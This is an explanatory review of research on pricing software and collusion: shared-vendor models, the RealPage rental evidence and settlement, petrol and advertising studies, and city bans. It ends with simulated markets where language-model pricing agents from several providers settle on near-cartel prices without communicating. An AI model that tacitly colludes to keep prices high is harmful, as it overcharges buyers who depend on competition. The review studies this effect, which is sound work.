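| | Hotel A's price when A is quiet and B is busy | Hotel A's price when both are busy |
|---|---|---|
| No pooled data, separate algorithms or a shared vendor | 2.83 | 3.83 |
| Pooled data, separate algorithms | 2.93 | 4.00 |
| Pooled data, shared vendor | 3.00 | 4.33 |

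In this case, sharing a vendor is harmless until the vendor can pool the firms' data, because without pooling it sets the same prices as separate algorithms would. The vendor would like to raise A's price when B is busy, but it can't do that with a rule for A that uses only A's bookings.

Pooling data also changes where guests stay. Without pooling, a quiet hotel lets one more room when its neighbour is busy, because the neighbour's higher price sends guests over. With pooled data and a shared vendor, the quiet hotel raises its own price enough that it lets no extra rooms. Guests at the two hotels together lose 0.50 from pooling if the hotels share a vendor and 0.17 if they use separate algorithms. Total welfare, which also includes the hotels' profits, falls by 0.17 from pooling with a shared vendor but rises by 0.04 with separate algorithms.

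Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal find the same reversal in their model and see it as support for antitrust scrutiny of shared algorithms that use competitors' data. The reversal also suggests that a ban on pooling data would make more sense for shared vendors than for firms that buy market data and set their own prices.

Some evidence of these effects comes from outside rents and hotels. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies electricity markets in which competitors let third-party software set their offers. Its model with energy storage reproduces the price and welfare effects described by Harrington and Ortner, and by Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal. Its data are consistent with a common provider turning shared information about scarcity into correlated bids. The paper estimates that the withheld supply costs consumers about $5.5 million a year.

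### A vendor that works for the firms' joint profit

*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models a different vendor, one that wants to maximize its clients' combined profits. The firms all use this vendor and sell identical products, so the cheapest takes the whole market. Demand rises and falls over time. In the equilibrium, the firms can keep prices high because each knows that if any of them undercuts the others, prices will drop to cost for good. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without communicating or agreeing to do so.

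Such collusion is most fragile when demand is strong, because that is when a firm can gain the most by undercutting. Consider two firms with zero costs and total demand of a − p, where a is 12 or 8 with equal probability each period. A monopolist would charge 6 and earn 36 when a is 12, and charge 4 and earn 16 when a is 8. Suppose the firms value next period's profit at half of this period's. If they know that a is 12 and the collusive price is 6, a firm that complies gets 18 now and future profits worth 13 today, for a total of 31. A firm that undercuts slightly gets almost 36 at once, so it cheats.

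If the vendor reveals demand, the firms can avoid cheating only by charging less when demand is strong, a pattern economists call a price war during a boom. Lower profits in good times also reduce what the firms expect to earn in the future, which makes cheating more tempting, so the price has to fall further. In the best equilibrium they can sustain, the price is 4 when demand is 8 and only about 1.53 when demand is 12.

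The vendor can prevent the price war by not telling the firms whether demand is strong. It recommends a price of 5 every time, which is the monopoly price for average demand. A firm that doesn't know whether demand is strong or weak expects to earn 25 by undercutting and the same by complying (12.5 now and 12.5 in future value), so it gains nothing by undercutting. The average price rises from about 2.76 to 5. When demand is weak, the firms charge more than a monopolist would, because a lower price would reveal the state of demand.

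The more patient the firms are, the less the vendor needs to hide from them. With a discount factor of at least 0.58 in this example, the vendor could reveal demand fully and the firms would still charge the full monopoly prices, 6 and 4. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that for intermediate discount factors, the best policy reveals demand when it is weak and hides it above some cutoff, so prices are flexible in slumps and rigid in booms. This policy raises prices at every level of demand compared with full disclosure. Collusion fails if the discount factor is below (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of firms. Ten firms would need a discount factor of at least 0.9, so the model fits concentrated markets better than fragmented ones.

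Earlier work found that more accurate forecasts could help consumers by setting off price wars. In this model, a vendor can avoid these price wars by hiding the information that would trigger them, while still using the better forecasts. Greater accuracy then hurts consumers in a market with linear demand of uncertain strength, but helps them if the uncertainty is about costs.

The danger can remain even when the vendor doesn't hide demand, however. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the vendor should reveal everything when products differ and demand is linear, as in the hotel example. Harrington and Ortner attribute the difference in disclosure to when firms are tempted to cheat. In Harrington and Ortner's model, firms face strong and weak submarkets at the same time and decide whether to override across all of them at once. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's main model, firms are tempted in particular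 periods, and the vendor can reduce the temptation by hiding which periods those are.

### Whose profit does the vendor maximise?

The two models also differ in whether products are identical and whether some firms can stay out, so comparing them does not show what produces the markup. Changing only the vendor's aim in the hotel example, with many firms and committed prices, isolates its effect. If the vendor gives the software away and tries to maximise its clients' joint profit, it can add 0.94 to every price before a firm would do better by staying out. Prices become 5.28 and 3.28, and the average rises from 3.33 to 4.28. The whole markup comes from the change of aim, because the firms, their information and the customers are the same as before.

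The markup also depends on how useful the software is. If demand varied between 14 and 6 instead of 12 and 8, firms would lose so much by not using it that the vendor could impose the full cartel prices. In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, Harrington (2026) reports that the markup also rises with the variation in demand in a hub-and-spoke cartel, where rivals coordinate through a common third party. This is a problem for regulators, who might take a valuable service as a sign that the vendor is innocent. Harrington also expects such a vendor to be a better hub than an ordinary supplier, because it sees every client's prices and can cut off any client that cheats.

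The price that maximizes the vendor's fee differs from the price that maximizes joint profit only because a firm that stays out benefits from the markup. Suppose the vendor had just two clients and, if one left, could make the other compete. The firm that left would earn the competitive profit of 22.2, compared with 26.0 if it stayed at cartel prices. The vendor could then charge each client 3.8 for cartel prices, instead of 1.0 for competitive ones, so maximizing its fee would lead it to the cartel outcome. Harrington's 2022 paper rules this out by assuming, again because of competition law, that the algorithm can't respond to a rival's adoption decision, although a real vendor knows who its clients are. In a later article, *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington accepts that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices, meaning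 prices above the benchmark, without its clients' support or even their knowledge.

A flat fee therefore makes the harmless result more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, and establishing the vendor's actual aim takes evidence. Theorists mostly assume an aim. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), for example, assumes that the third party deciding which demand signals two firms receive shares the firms' interests. For RealPage, Sugaya and Wolitzky point to the company's sales line that "a rising tide raises all ships", and to rent estimates that fit joint profit maximisation better than individual profit maximisation. They also note that RealPage withholds detailed market data even from clients who ask for it. This is consistent with their model, although RealPage's stated reason is antitrust risk. They take no position on whether the evidence that RealPage maximises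 joint profit is compelling. Their model also leaves out landlords who don't subscribe, while in Harrington and Ortner's model the non-subscribers keep the average price down.

Harrington and Ortner disclose that a defendant in private litigation over a data analytics company had retained Harrington, and state that nobody connected with the litigation funded or reviewed their paper. Anyone can check the algebra, so any bias would have to lie in the choice of assumptions. The most important assumption, that the vendor seeks the highest licence fee, favours defendants. But Harrington's work also predicts that clients' average prices rise with the adoption rate if there is an agreement and stay flat if there is none, so plaintiffs can use price data to test the vendor's aim.

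## Did prices rise where rivals used the same pricing software?

Most of the field evidence comes from American apartment buildings, where landlords began to adopt rent-setting software around 2005. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) traced its spread through 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, managed by more than 11,000 companies. By 2019 the software covered about a third of the apartments, and all 20 of the largest management companies had adopted it. More than 95% of the companies using such software by then were customers of one vendor, RealPage.

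### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage sells landlords a pricing product, YieldStar, along with software for everyday work such as collecting rent and managing leases. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing and Housing Justice*, which draws on investigative reporting, YieldStar collected occupancy rates, lease renewals, concessions and the rents that other participating landlords charged. Each day it recommended a rent for every available apartment.

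RealPage says that a building's own rents and vacancies determine whether its rent should rise, fall or stay the same. Pooled, anonymised data from many landlords then help to estimate how sensitive renters are to price, and so how far the rent should move. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that this does not specify whether the software estimates how renters respond when one building raises its rent or when every building on YieldStar does. Tenants can move across the street if only their building raises its rent. Fewer have somewhere cheaper to go if every building does, so demand looks less sensitive and the most profitable rent is higher. Rents based on this second estimate are those a cartel would charge, whereas rents based on the first are competitive. Nobody outside the company and the litigation knows which estimate the software used.

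RealPage's software let managers accept its recommended rents or review them. The Justice Department alleged in its 2024 complaint that RealPage pressed clients to turn on automatic acceptance. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the department also alleged that managers who rejected a recommendation had to give a business reason for each floor plan separately. RealPage says that landlords are free to ignore its advice and that it often recommends cuts, according to Fortune's *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide* (2025). Press reports put acceptance at 80–90%, about twice the rate in the complaint, but the complaint did not count rents that were only close to the recommendation.

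Prosecutors also objected to features that held rents up. RealPage agreed in a November 2025 settlement with the Justice Department to remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases or align competitors' prices, ProPublica reported. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and said it had already made or planned the changes.

YieldStar had a rival of similar size, Lease Rent Options (LRO), until RealPage bought LRO in December 2017. RealPage says the two products kept separate databases after the purchase, and the Justice Department accepted that LRO needed less private data from competitors than YieldStar did. Researchers can therefore check whether landlords who used the same product priced more like a group than landlords who used different products.

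### Rents in slumps and recoveries

Prosecutors reported that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. Nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to the software without knowing how rents changed in similar buildings over the same months.

Calder-Wang and Kim made that comparison for 2005–2019. They used conference surveys, vendors' announcements and social media to work out who had adopted which product and when, then compared adopters with non-adopters in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of the rent range. In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, adopters' rents were 3.8% lower than they would otherwise have been. By 2015 they were 2.7% higher, and adopters' occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower.

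Coordination should keep rents up, so it is hard to use it to explain rents that fall faster in a slump. The faster fall fits a simpler explanation, that the software detects a change in demand before a human manager does. The authors also report that adopters filled more apartments in the recession, but their preferred estimate of the gain for 2009 is 0.4 points, with a margin of error about twice as large. If the software limited rent cuts at that time, the limits evidently didn't stop its users from cutting rents more than their neighbours did.

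The evidence from the recovery is harder to interpret, because a landlord who spots a boom early and a member of a cartel would both charge more and accept some empty apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without the software charged about 1.5 times their most profitable markup in 2009–2011 but only 0.7 times in 2016–2019. Some of the later rent gap between adopters and non-adopters therefore reflects non-adopters charging less than they profitably could have. Renters in adopters' buildings still paid that part of the gap, but it would have existed even if each landlord had used a different program.

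The study tested for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. If the software only helps landlords follow demand, adopters' rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as more landlords adopt it. If it is used to set rents for its users as a group, a larger group has more market power, so rents should rise while occupancy falls. The results fit the second pattern. When YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood (a census tract) rose by ten percentage points, its users' rents rose by about 0.4% and their occupancy fell by 0.4 points. For LRO, the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. The rival product's share made no significant difference.

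This is better evidence than the boom years provide, because a neighbourhood that was simply becoming popular would have had fuller buildings as well as higher rents. However, rising costs could produce the same pattern if they rose most where the software was spreading. The rent effect for YieldStar is also no longer statistically significant when measured by postal zone instead of the smaller census tract.

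### Testing for joint pricing

Outsiders can't observe a landlord's cost of letting an apartment, so they can't observe the markup either. Calder-Wang and Kim used data from ten cities to estimate how renters choose between buildings. They then inferred each adopter's costs twice, once assuming it priced alone and once assuming it priced jointly with other users of the same product.

Suppose an apartment rents for $1,800. By their estimate, a typical building loses about 3.26% of its tenants when it raises rent by 1%. A landlord who cared only about its own profits would choose a markup of 1,800 / 3.26, or about $552, which implies a cost of $1,248. A landlord who also cared about the profits of other users of the software might choose $577, which implies a cost of $1,223. A building's true cost shouldn't depend on how many similar buildings are nearby. If the implied costs depend on this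 under only one of the two assumptions, the other assumption fits the data better.

For 2009–2017, the test favoured joint pricing among users of YieldStar, with a statistic of 2.8, and among users of LRO, with 2.2 (values above 1.96 are significant). There was no significant evidence that users of one product coordinated with users of the other. Treating all the buildings under one management company as if they had a single owner did not change these findings.

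If a shared product raises rents, the 2017 purchase should have raised them most where YieldStar and LRO had previously divided the market. The authors found no significant change in rents or occupancy, and for 2018–2019 the test couldn't distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's customers from independent pricing. They attribute this to the separate databases. That explanation is plausible, but a critic could equally read the result as a failed prediction.

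From these results, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing raised the average markup by $24.90 per apartment per month in 2019, or 1.4% of an average rent of $1,798. A quarter of local markets had increases above $36.80. If all of RealPage's customers had priced as one group, the average increase would have been $53.10. The paper leads with $25, but their conference slides from the same month lead with $53, so press and court references to their estimate can differ by a factor of two. Across 4.2 million apartments, $24.90 a month comes to about $1.25 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its own monthly total of $105 million.

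The test only compares two explanations of how landlords set rents, and the one it favours may still be wrong. It also has to detect a small difference, about $25 in an unobserved cost of more than $1,200. The data include one asking rent per year and end before RealPage launched YieldStar's successor in 2020. The authors never saw the algorithm, so they can't say how joint pricing came about. They state in their slides that the results are not forensic evidence of collusion.

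### Why the White House estimate was larger

In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that price coordination cost renters in buildings that used RealPage's software $70 a month, and a total of $3.8 billion in 2023.

| Estimate | Cost per apartment per month | Share of rent |
|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, users of each product price together (2019) | $24.90 | 1.4% |
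| Calder-Wang and Kim, all RealPage customers price together (2019) | $53.10 | 3.0% |
| Council of Economic Advisers (2023) | $70 | 4% |

The Council of Economic Advisers assumed coordination rather than testing for it, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier results, and calculated what it would cost. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains the method. A single building that raises rent by 1% loses 4.79% of its tenants, but if all apartment buildings did so, they would lose only 1.93%. For a group of landlords in between, the Council estimated the loss by drawing a straight line between these two numbers according to the group's share of the market.

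Suppose one product covers 22% of the apartments in a city where the average rent is $1,750. The straight line gives a price sensitivity of 4.79 − 0.22 × 2.86, or about 4.16. A group that faces this sensitivity and charges $1,750 must have costs of about $1,329. A single landlord with the same costs would charge $1,680, so coordination adds $70 to the rent.

Newer estimates of demand don't explain the gap between the two studies. Using Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 figures, 3.26 and 1.30, would raise the answer in this example to about $118. Most of the gap probably comes from where tenants go when they leave. Coordination raises profits only if tenants who leave one building move to another in the group. The Council drew a straight line between two averages, which implies that about 60% of tenants who leave a building because of its rent go to another apartment building. Calder-Wang and Kim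 estimate directly that only 21% move to another building in their data. If that 21% spread evenly, only three or four tenants in a hundred would move to a building with the same product, compared with 13 in the Council's calculation. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the Council counted more buildings as apartments, but Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate deserves more weight because it is more detailed.

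Both groups call their figures lower bounds because landlords without the software may raise their own rents when their neighbours do. Neither group measured this effect, and the figures are lower bounds only if landlords using the software did coordinate.

### Higher rents without collusion

Better information can raise some rents without coordination, since a landlord who learns that demand is strong will charge more. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, ask how much of the rise this could explain. Nobody outside RealPage knows what each landlord learned from the software, so the researchers consider every possible state of the landlords' knowledge, within limits, and work out which costs would make the observed rents consistent with each landlord pricing independently. If those costs are implausible even under the most favourable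 assumption about knowledge, better information can't fully explain the rents, which must have depended on a threat to punish landlords who undercut. The abstract of this preliminary draft gives no figure for either effect. The method can't rule out collusion, because collusive rents could also be consistent with independent pricing.

Another possibility is that the software misjudged demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies firms that each fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales and ignore their rivals' prices. If a landlord raises the rent by 5% in a month when competing landlords do the same, few tenants leave, because everywhere else costs more too. The program then underestimates how many tenants would leave if only that landlord raised the rent, and recommends another increase. This error makes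 the rents of competing buildings move together, which in turn sustains the error. In simulations fitted to the rental market around Boston, rents often settled above the competitive level, even though no firm had data from its rivals.

If this happened in practice, Calder-Wang and Kim's test could favour joint pricing even though the software was designed to maximise only each client's own profit. They raise a similar possibility, that a naive analysis of rents and vacancies would make renters seem less sensitive to rent than they are. With a shared provider, one such error would reach every client. The absence of a visible effect between YieldStar and LRO counts somewhat against this explanation, because the error should also have arisen between neighbouring buildings that used different products. The distinction makes no difference to renters, but it greatly affects what a regulator should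 ask the vendor to change.

### Do full buildings leave anything to gain?

In the most developed reply to the RealPage case, *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) argue that landlords gain little from coordination when their buildings are nearly full. Suppose a rent increase drives out ten tenants, four of whom would move to another building that uses the same software. If that building has four empty apartments, the two landlords together keep all four tenants. If it has only one, they keep one and lose the other three. So as buildings fill up, each landlord has less reason to consider the other's profits, and joint pricing comes closer to independent pricing.

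*Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by three of the same economists and lawyers and a fourth co-author (Doane, Froeb and colleagues), applies this to the American market. They read Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate as about 1.5% of rent, far below the double-digit overcharges of typical cartels, and argue that full buildings can explain the difference. Average occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026.

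At that rate a building with 200 apartments has about 11 empty. By Calder-Wang and Kim's numbers, a 1.4% rent increase would drive out about nine of its tenants, and two of them would move to another building in the data. Neighbouring buildings would usually have room for them. Some buildings are much fuller than average, and landlords may hold apartments back for better-paying tenants, so the argument will apply in some cases. But the small estimate can be explained without it. A group that covers a quarter or a third of the apartments, and whose departing tenants mostly find housing elsewhere, would have modest market power even if half its apartments were empty. And Calder-Wang and Kim's test already allows the cost of letting one more apartment to rise as a building fills.

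Doane and colleagues go further and argue that sharing occupancy data may lower rents. A landlord who sees only its own vacancies sets a rent that suits average conditions. If it can see that the building next door is half empty, it knows its neighbour will cut rents, so it cuts its own. When the neighbour is full, both charge more. On their account, the landlords then compete in each situation separately and the average rent falls, much as average prices fall when two shops start offering discounts to customers who live nearer the other shop. By contrast, in the previous section's hotel example, where rooms never ran out, guests were worse off when a shared vendor pooled the hotels' data. Which model describes apartments depends on how often buildings are full.

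They add that better forecasts make landlords less inclined to leave apartments empty while they wait for a richer tenant, which should lower rents and fill buildings. RealPage's lawyer has said its software has these effects. The data up to 2019 don't show that this was generally true. After 2011, adopters had higher rents and emptier buildings than comparable non-adopters, and their occupancy fell further as more of their neighbours adopted the software. Better forecasts may still have kept rents and vacancies from being even higher, since nobody knows what the same landlords would have done with better forecasts but no pooled data.

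Froeb and Tschantz disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. Their results come from a model and computer experiments, so they show what could happen in a market with full buildings, not what happened in Seattle or Atlanta.

### Harrington's test

A court usually needs to know whether landlords had an agreement, and high rents alone don't establish that. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, proposes a way to infer an agreement from prices. In his model, a vendor that sells to firms one by one adds no markup, for the reason given in the previous section. If the firms have agreed to adopt together, the vendor acts as their cartel manager and can set higher prices the more firms it manages.

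The hotel example from the previous section shows the size of the difference. Average demand is 10, rooms cost nothing to let, and non-adopters choose their own best price.

| Share of hotels that adopt | Adopters' average price, independent adoption | Adopters' average price, coordinated adoption | Non-adopters' price, coordinated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.33 | 3.58 | 3.35 |
| 50% | 3.33 | 3.90 | 3.41 |
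| 75% | 3.33 | 4.35 | 3.54 |
| 100% | 3.33 | 5.00 | – |

An investigator can therefore look for two signs: adopters' average price rises with the adoption rate, and adopters charge more on average than non-adopters. The averages have to cover both good times and bad, since adopters' prices swing more in either case.

The neighbourhood comparison shows the first sign among RealPage's customers. The second sign is weaker. In a simple average of Calder-Wang and Kim's yearly estimates for 2007–2018, adopters' rents were only about 0.7% higher than non-adopters', and that period had more years of recovery than of recession.

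Harrington offers the test as one piece of circumstantial evidence among several. It could wrongly suggest an agreement if a vendor priced for the group on its own initiative, perhaps to impress clients with higher profits. Prices would then rise with adoption even though no landlords had agreed to anything. The programming error that Baek, Farias and Wu describe might have the same effect. The test could also miss an agreement to adopt together if the landlords' buildings were nearly full, because they might gain so little that their rents hardly rose.

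### Petrol stations and advertising auctions

The evidence that prices rose is clearer in German petrol retailing. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that pricing software increased stations' profit margins only where they had local competitors, which is hard to explain if the software merely followed demand better. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, according to the abstract that Harrington quotes. Doane and colleagues report that margins rose by roughly 28% where two stations competed and both adopted it.

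That figure is a percentage of the margin, not the pump price, so it isn't comparable with the 1.4% increase in rent. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the landlord's markup at about $550, so the $25 increase is around 4.5% of the markup. The effect on petrol stations is still about six times as large. Each station was one of only two sellers, and a petrol station usually has enough pumps to serve a rival's customers too.

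The German study is better evidence about the effects of pricing software than about the effects of sharing a provider. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station priced. One vendor, a2i Systems, had many customers in Germany, but the researchers couldn't tell from a change in pricing which program a station was using. Two stations with different algorithms that had each learned not to undercut would look the same in the data as two stations sharing one algorithm.

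In online advertising the common agent is easier to identify. Companies bid on keywords to appear beside Google's search results, and many let a marketing agency bid for them. An agency with two rival clients has no reason to let them outbid each other. Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, studied nearly 40 million keyword auctions and the mergers that brought rival advertisers under one agency. They estimate that the average rise in concentration from these mergers cut Google's revenue by about 11%. The price falls here because the firms sharing an agent are buyers.

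This study has an advantage over the rental research because advertisers whose agencies merged didn't choose to share an agency with a rival. But the study can't separate the effect of automated bidding from that of ordinary instructions by the agency's staff, and the result may not apply to sellers with thousands of small competitors.

### Rents after the bans

Several cities have banned the practice, which could provide the experiment that the apartment data lack. Since October 14, 2024, San Francisco has prohibited software that uses competitors' non-public data to recommend rents or vacancies, according to the city's *Algorithmic devices that set rent are prohibited in San Francisco*. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists laws that took effect in Philadelphia in February 2025, Berkeley in January 2026, Minneapolis in March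 2026 and Santa Ana in April 2026.

Opponents already cite rents in these places as proof that the bans have failed. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) reports that asking rents rose by 7.3% in a year in New York, which also has a ban, and by 16.9% in San Francisco. These figures can't show what the bans did because they aren't compared with rents in similar cities without a ban. Even if a ban removed the whole 1.4% that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate, rents in San Francisco would still have risen by about 15%.

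No controlled study of the bans or lawsuits seems to have appeared yet. A convincing one would track individual buildings on both sides of a city boundary, with records of which had used pooled data and when they stopped. The stopping dates are hard to establish because RealPage says it made some of its changes before the settlement, and landlords may have switched off features as soon as tenants began to sue in 2022. If the effect is one or two per cent, wrong dates for a few buildings could hide it.

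## What happens when rivals let the same language model set prices?

In the rental cases, a vendor designed a pricing product and sold it to competing landlords. A shopkeeper can instead ask a general-purpose chatbot what to charge. The chatbot's developer usually has no stake in the answer, but if the model tends to avoid price wars, rivals who ask it will all get advice with that tendency, and prices may still end up high. Firms have only recently begun to let language models set prices, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulated markets.

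### The standard experiment

The usual design comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two copies of GPT-4 each ran a simulated firm for 300 periods. In every period, each copy set a price, then received both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit. The copies weren't given the demand formula and couldn't exchange messages. Each copy's only memory was a table of the last 100 periods and its own notes.

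Suppose 100 customers come to this market each period and each unit costs 1 to supply. If the firms compete, each charges 1.47 and earns 22.3. In a cartel, each would charge 1.93 and earn 33.7. If one firm stays at 1.93 while the other cuts its price to 1.66, the firm that cut earns 41.2 and its rival earns 20.0. Both firms will therefore stay at 1.93 only if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut.

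Researchers summarise the outcome with a collusion index, which is 0 when firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the cartel profit. If the competitive profit is 22.3 and the cartel profit is 33.7, a profit of 28 gives (28 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3), or 0.5. The index is negative if firms charge less than the competitive price, or so far above the cartel price that most customers leave.

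Prices in the original experiment settled above the competitive level, and small changes to the wording of the instructions affected them greatly. When the instructions stressed not undermining profitability, many runs came close to cartel profits. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales. To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and her colleagues rewound finished simulations and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war. Prices then rose, so this worry was probably part of the cause.

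*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the wording about profitability and 29% of runs with the wording about undercutting. Only about 5% of the profitability runs and none of the undercutting runs ended above the cartel price.

### Which differences weaken collusion?

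Rivals in these experiments used the same model, instructions and data, so the results can't show which of the three matters. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed them one at a time. They used an open 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and ran each combination ten times.

Theory suggests that a firm's decision to undercut a cartel should depend on how much it values future profit and how likely its rival is to notice. In the example above, a firm that undercuts gains 7.4 once, then loses 11.5 in every later period if its rival responds by competing. A firm that cares only about current profit will therefore always undercut, while one that values next period's profit at 39% or more of this period's has no incentive to. If the rival notices a cut only a quarter of the time, that threshold rises to 72%.

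Keppo and colleagues report how far prices rose above 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower when there are more sellers, so the table below uses a separate one for each market size. The index values are approximate because they are calculated as if every seller in a market charged the average price.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Approximate collusion index |
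|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 1.47 | 0.91 |
| One patient, one that cares only about today | 1.62 | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 1.58 | 1.47 | 0.36 |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 1.78 | 1.47 | 0.87 |
| Three patient sellers | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Four patient sellers | 1.63 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Five patient sellers | 1.51 | 1.31 | 0.36 |

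Differences in patience and data cut the markup by more than half. A difference in model size barely changed the markup, but prices took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model kept its price fairly steady early on, and the smaller one gradually followed.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion fails with five sellers, because prices never settled and were only 3% above the paper's benchmark. But those prices were about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers. With three sellers, prices matched the cartel price exactly. More competitors do seem to limit collusion, but less than the published percentages suggest.

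The researchers also paired the language model with a Q-learning program, which is simpler software that learns prices by trial and error. The pair never settled, and prices ended about 2% above the competitive level when the program had stopped learning and 8% above that level when it was still learning.

### Mixing models from four providers

Competing firms can differ in which language model they use as well as in size. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the effect of this difference with the cheapest models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four firms, which either all used the same model, split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run, with the same instructions for every firm and reasoning at the lowest setting.

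The competitive price with four firms is 1.33 and the cartel price is 2.05. The last column shows how well buyers did, from 0 for the cartel outcome to 1 for the competitive one.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
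| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

Sharing a model isn't enough to produce a cartel. Four firms using Claude earned most of the cartel profit, while four using DeepSeek often priced near the competitive level. Sharing a model isn't necessary either, because the most collusive market mixed Gemini with Claude. The average index was 0.40 in single-model markets and 0.31 in mixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

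Lee traces most of the pattern to the first 30 periods. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell as firms undercut one another, until Gemini and Claude largely stopped reacting and the price stayed where it was. Markets with Gemini started at higher prices and usually ended at higher ones. GPT never stopped adjusting, and only 11 of the 100 runs that included it settled on a stable price, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

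Firms that kept prices high earned less than the rivals that undercut them. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek firms charged 1.79. At those prices, a DeepSeek firm sells about 27% more than a Gemini firm and earns about 18% more profit. The gap lasted because, once the market had settled, Gemini firms responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time. In head-to-head markets, firms using DeepSeek earned more than those using Claude, Claude firms earned more than Gemini firms, and all three earned more than GPT firms. If firms picked the model that earned the most against its rivals, they might all move to DeepSeek, and the markup would then be much smaller, but Lee didn't test how firms choose a model.

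The estimates for particular mixtures are uncertain. None of the seven mixing effects remains significant on Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons, although the price drop in the market with all four models does on a secondary test. That market also included GPT, so its low prices may be due more to one erratic model than to variety. Lee didn't test a market with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek but no GPT, which would help to separate the two explanations.

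### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Keppo and colleagues suggest encouraging different algorithms as a safeguard, while Lee finds that mixing models does not in itself reduce collusion. They disagree partly because Keppo and colleagues measured prices, while Lee's index is based on profits, which can fall as prices rise above the cartel level. GPT-only markets had the highest average price in Lee's experiment, 2.62, but the lowest index because that price drove so many customers away.

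Averaging Lee's prices instead gives 2.08 for single-model markets and 1.72 for mixed markets, even though each model ran a quarter of the firms in both groups. Most of the difference came from breaking up the GPT-only markets. Among markets without GPT, the averages were 1.90 for single-model markets and 1.82 for mixed ones.

The same problem affects a smaller test that Keppo and colleagues ran with GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the cartel price of 1.93, but the index was only about 0.14. When one of them cared only about immediate profit, the average price fell to 2.00, which left buyers better off, but the index rose to nearly 1.

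The experiments also varied different things. Keppo and colleagues compared large and small models from the same family, so their result is weak evidence about what happens when firms buy from separate providers. Lee compared providers but gave all the firms the same goal and price history. *Institutional AI* (2026) supports Lee's finding. According to Lee's summary, it found that in markets where two firms choose quantities instead of prices, pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

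The results suggest that collusion depends more on whether rivals have the same goals and information than on whether they have the same model. This makes a shared pricing product more worrying than a shared foundation model. A vendor can give all its clients the same instructions, planning horizon and data on rivals, while two shops that each write their own chatbot instructions will probably differ in all three.

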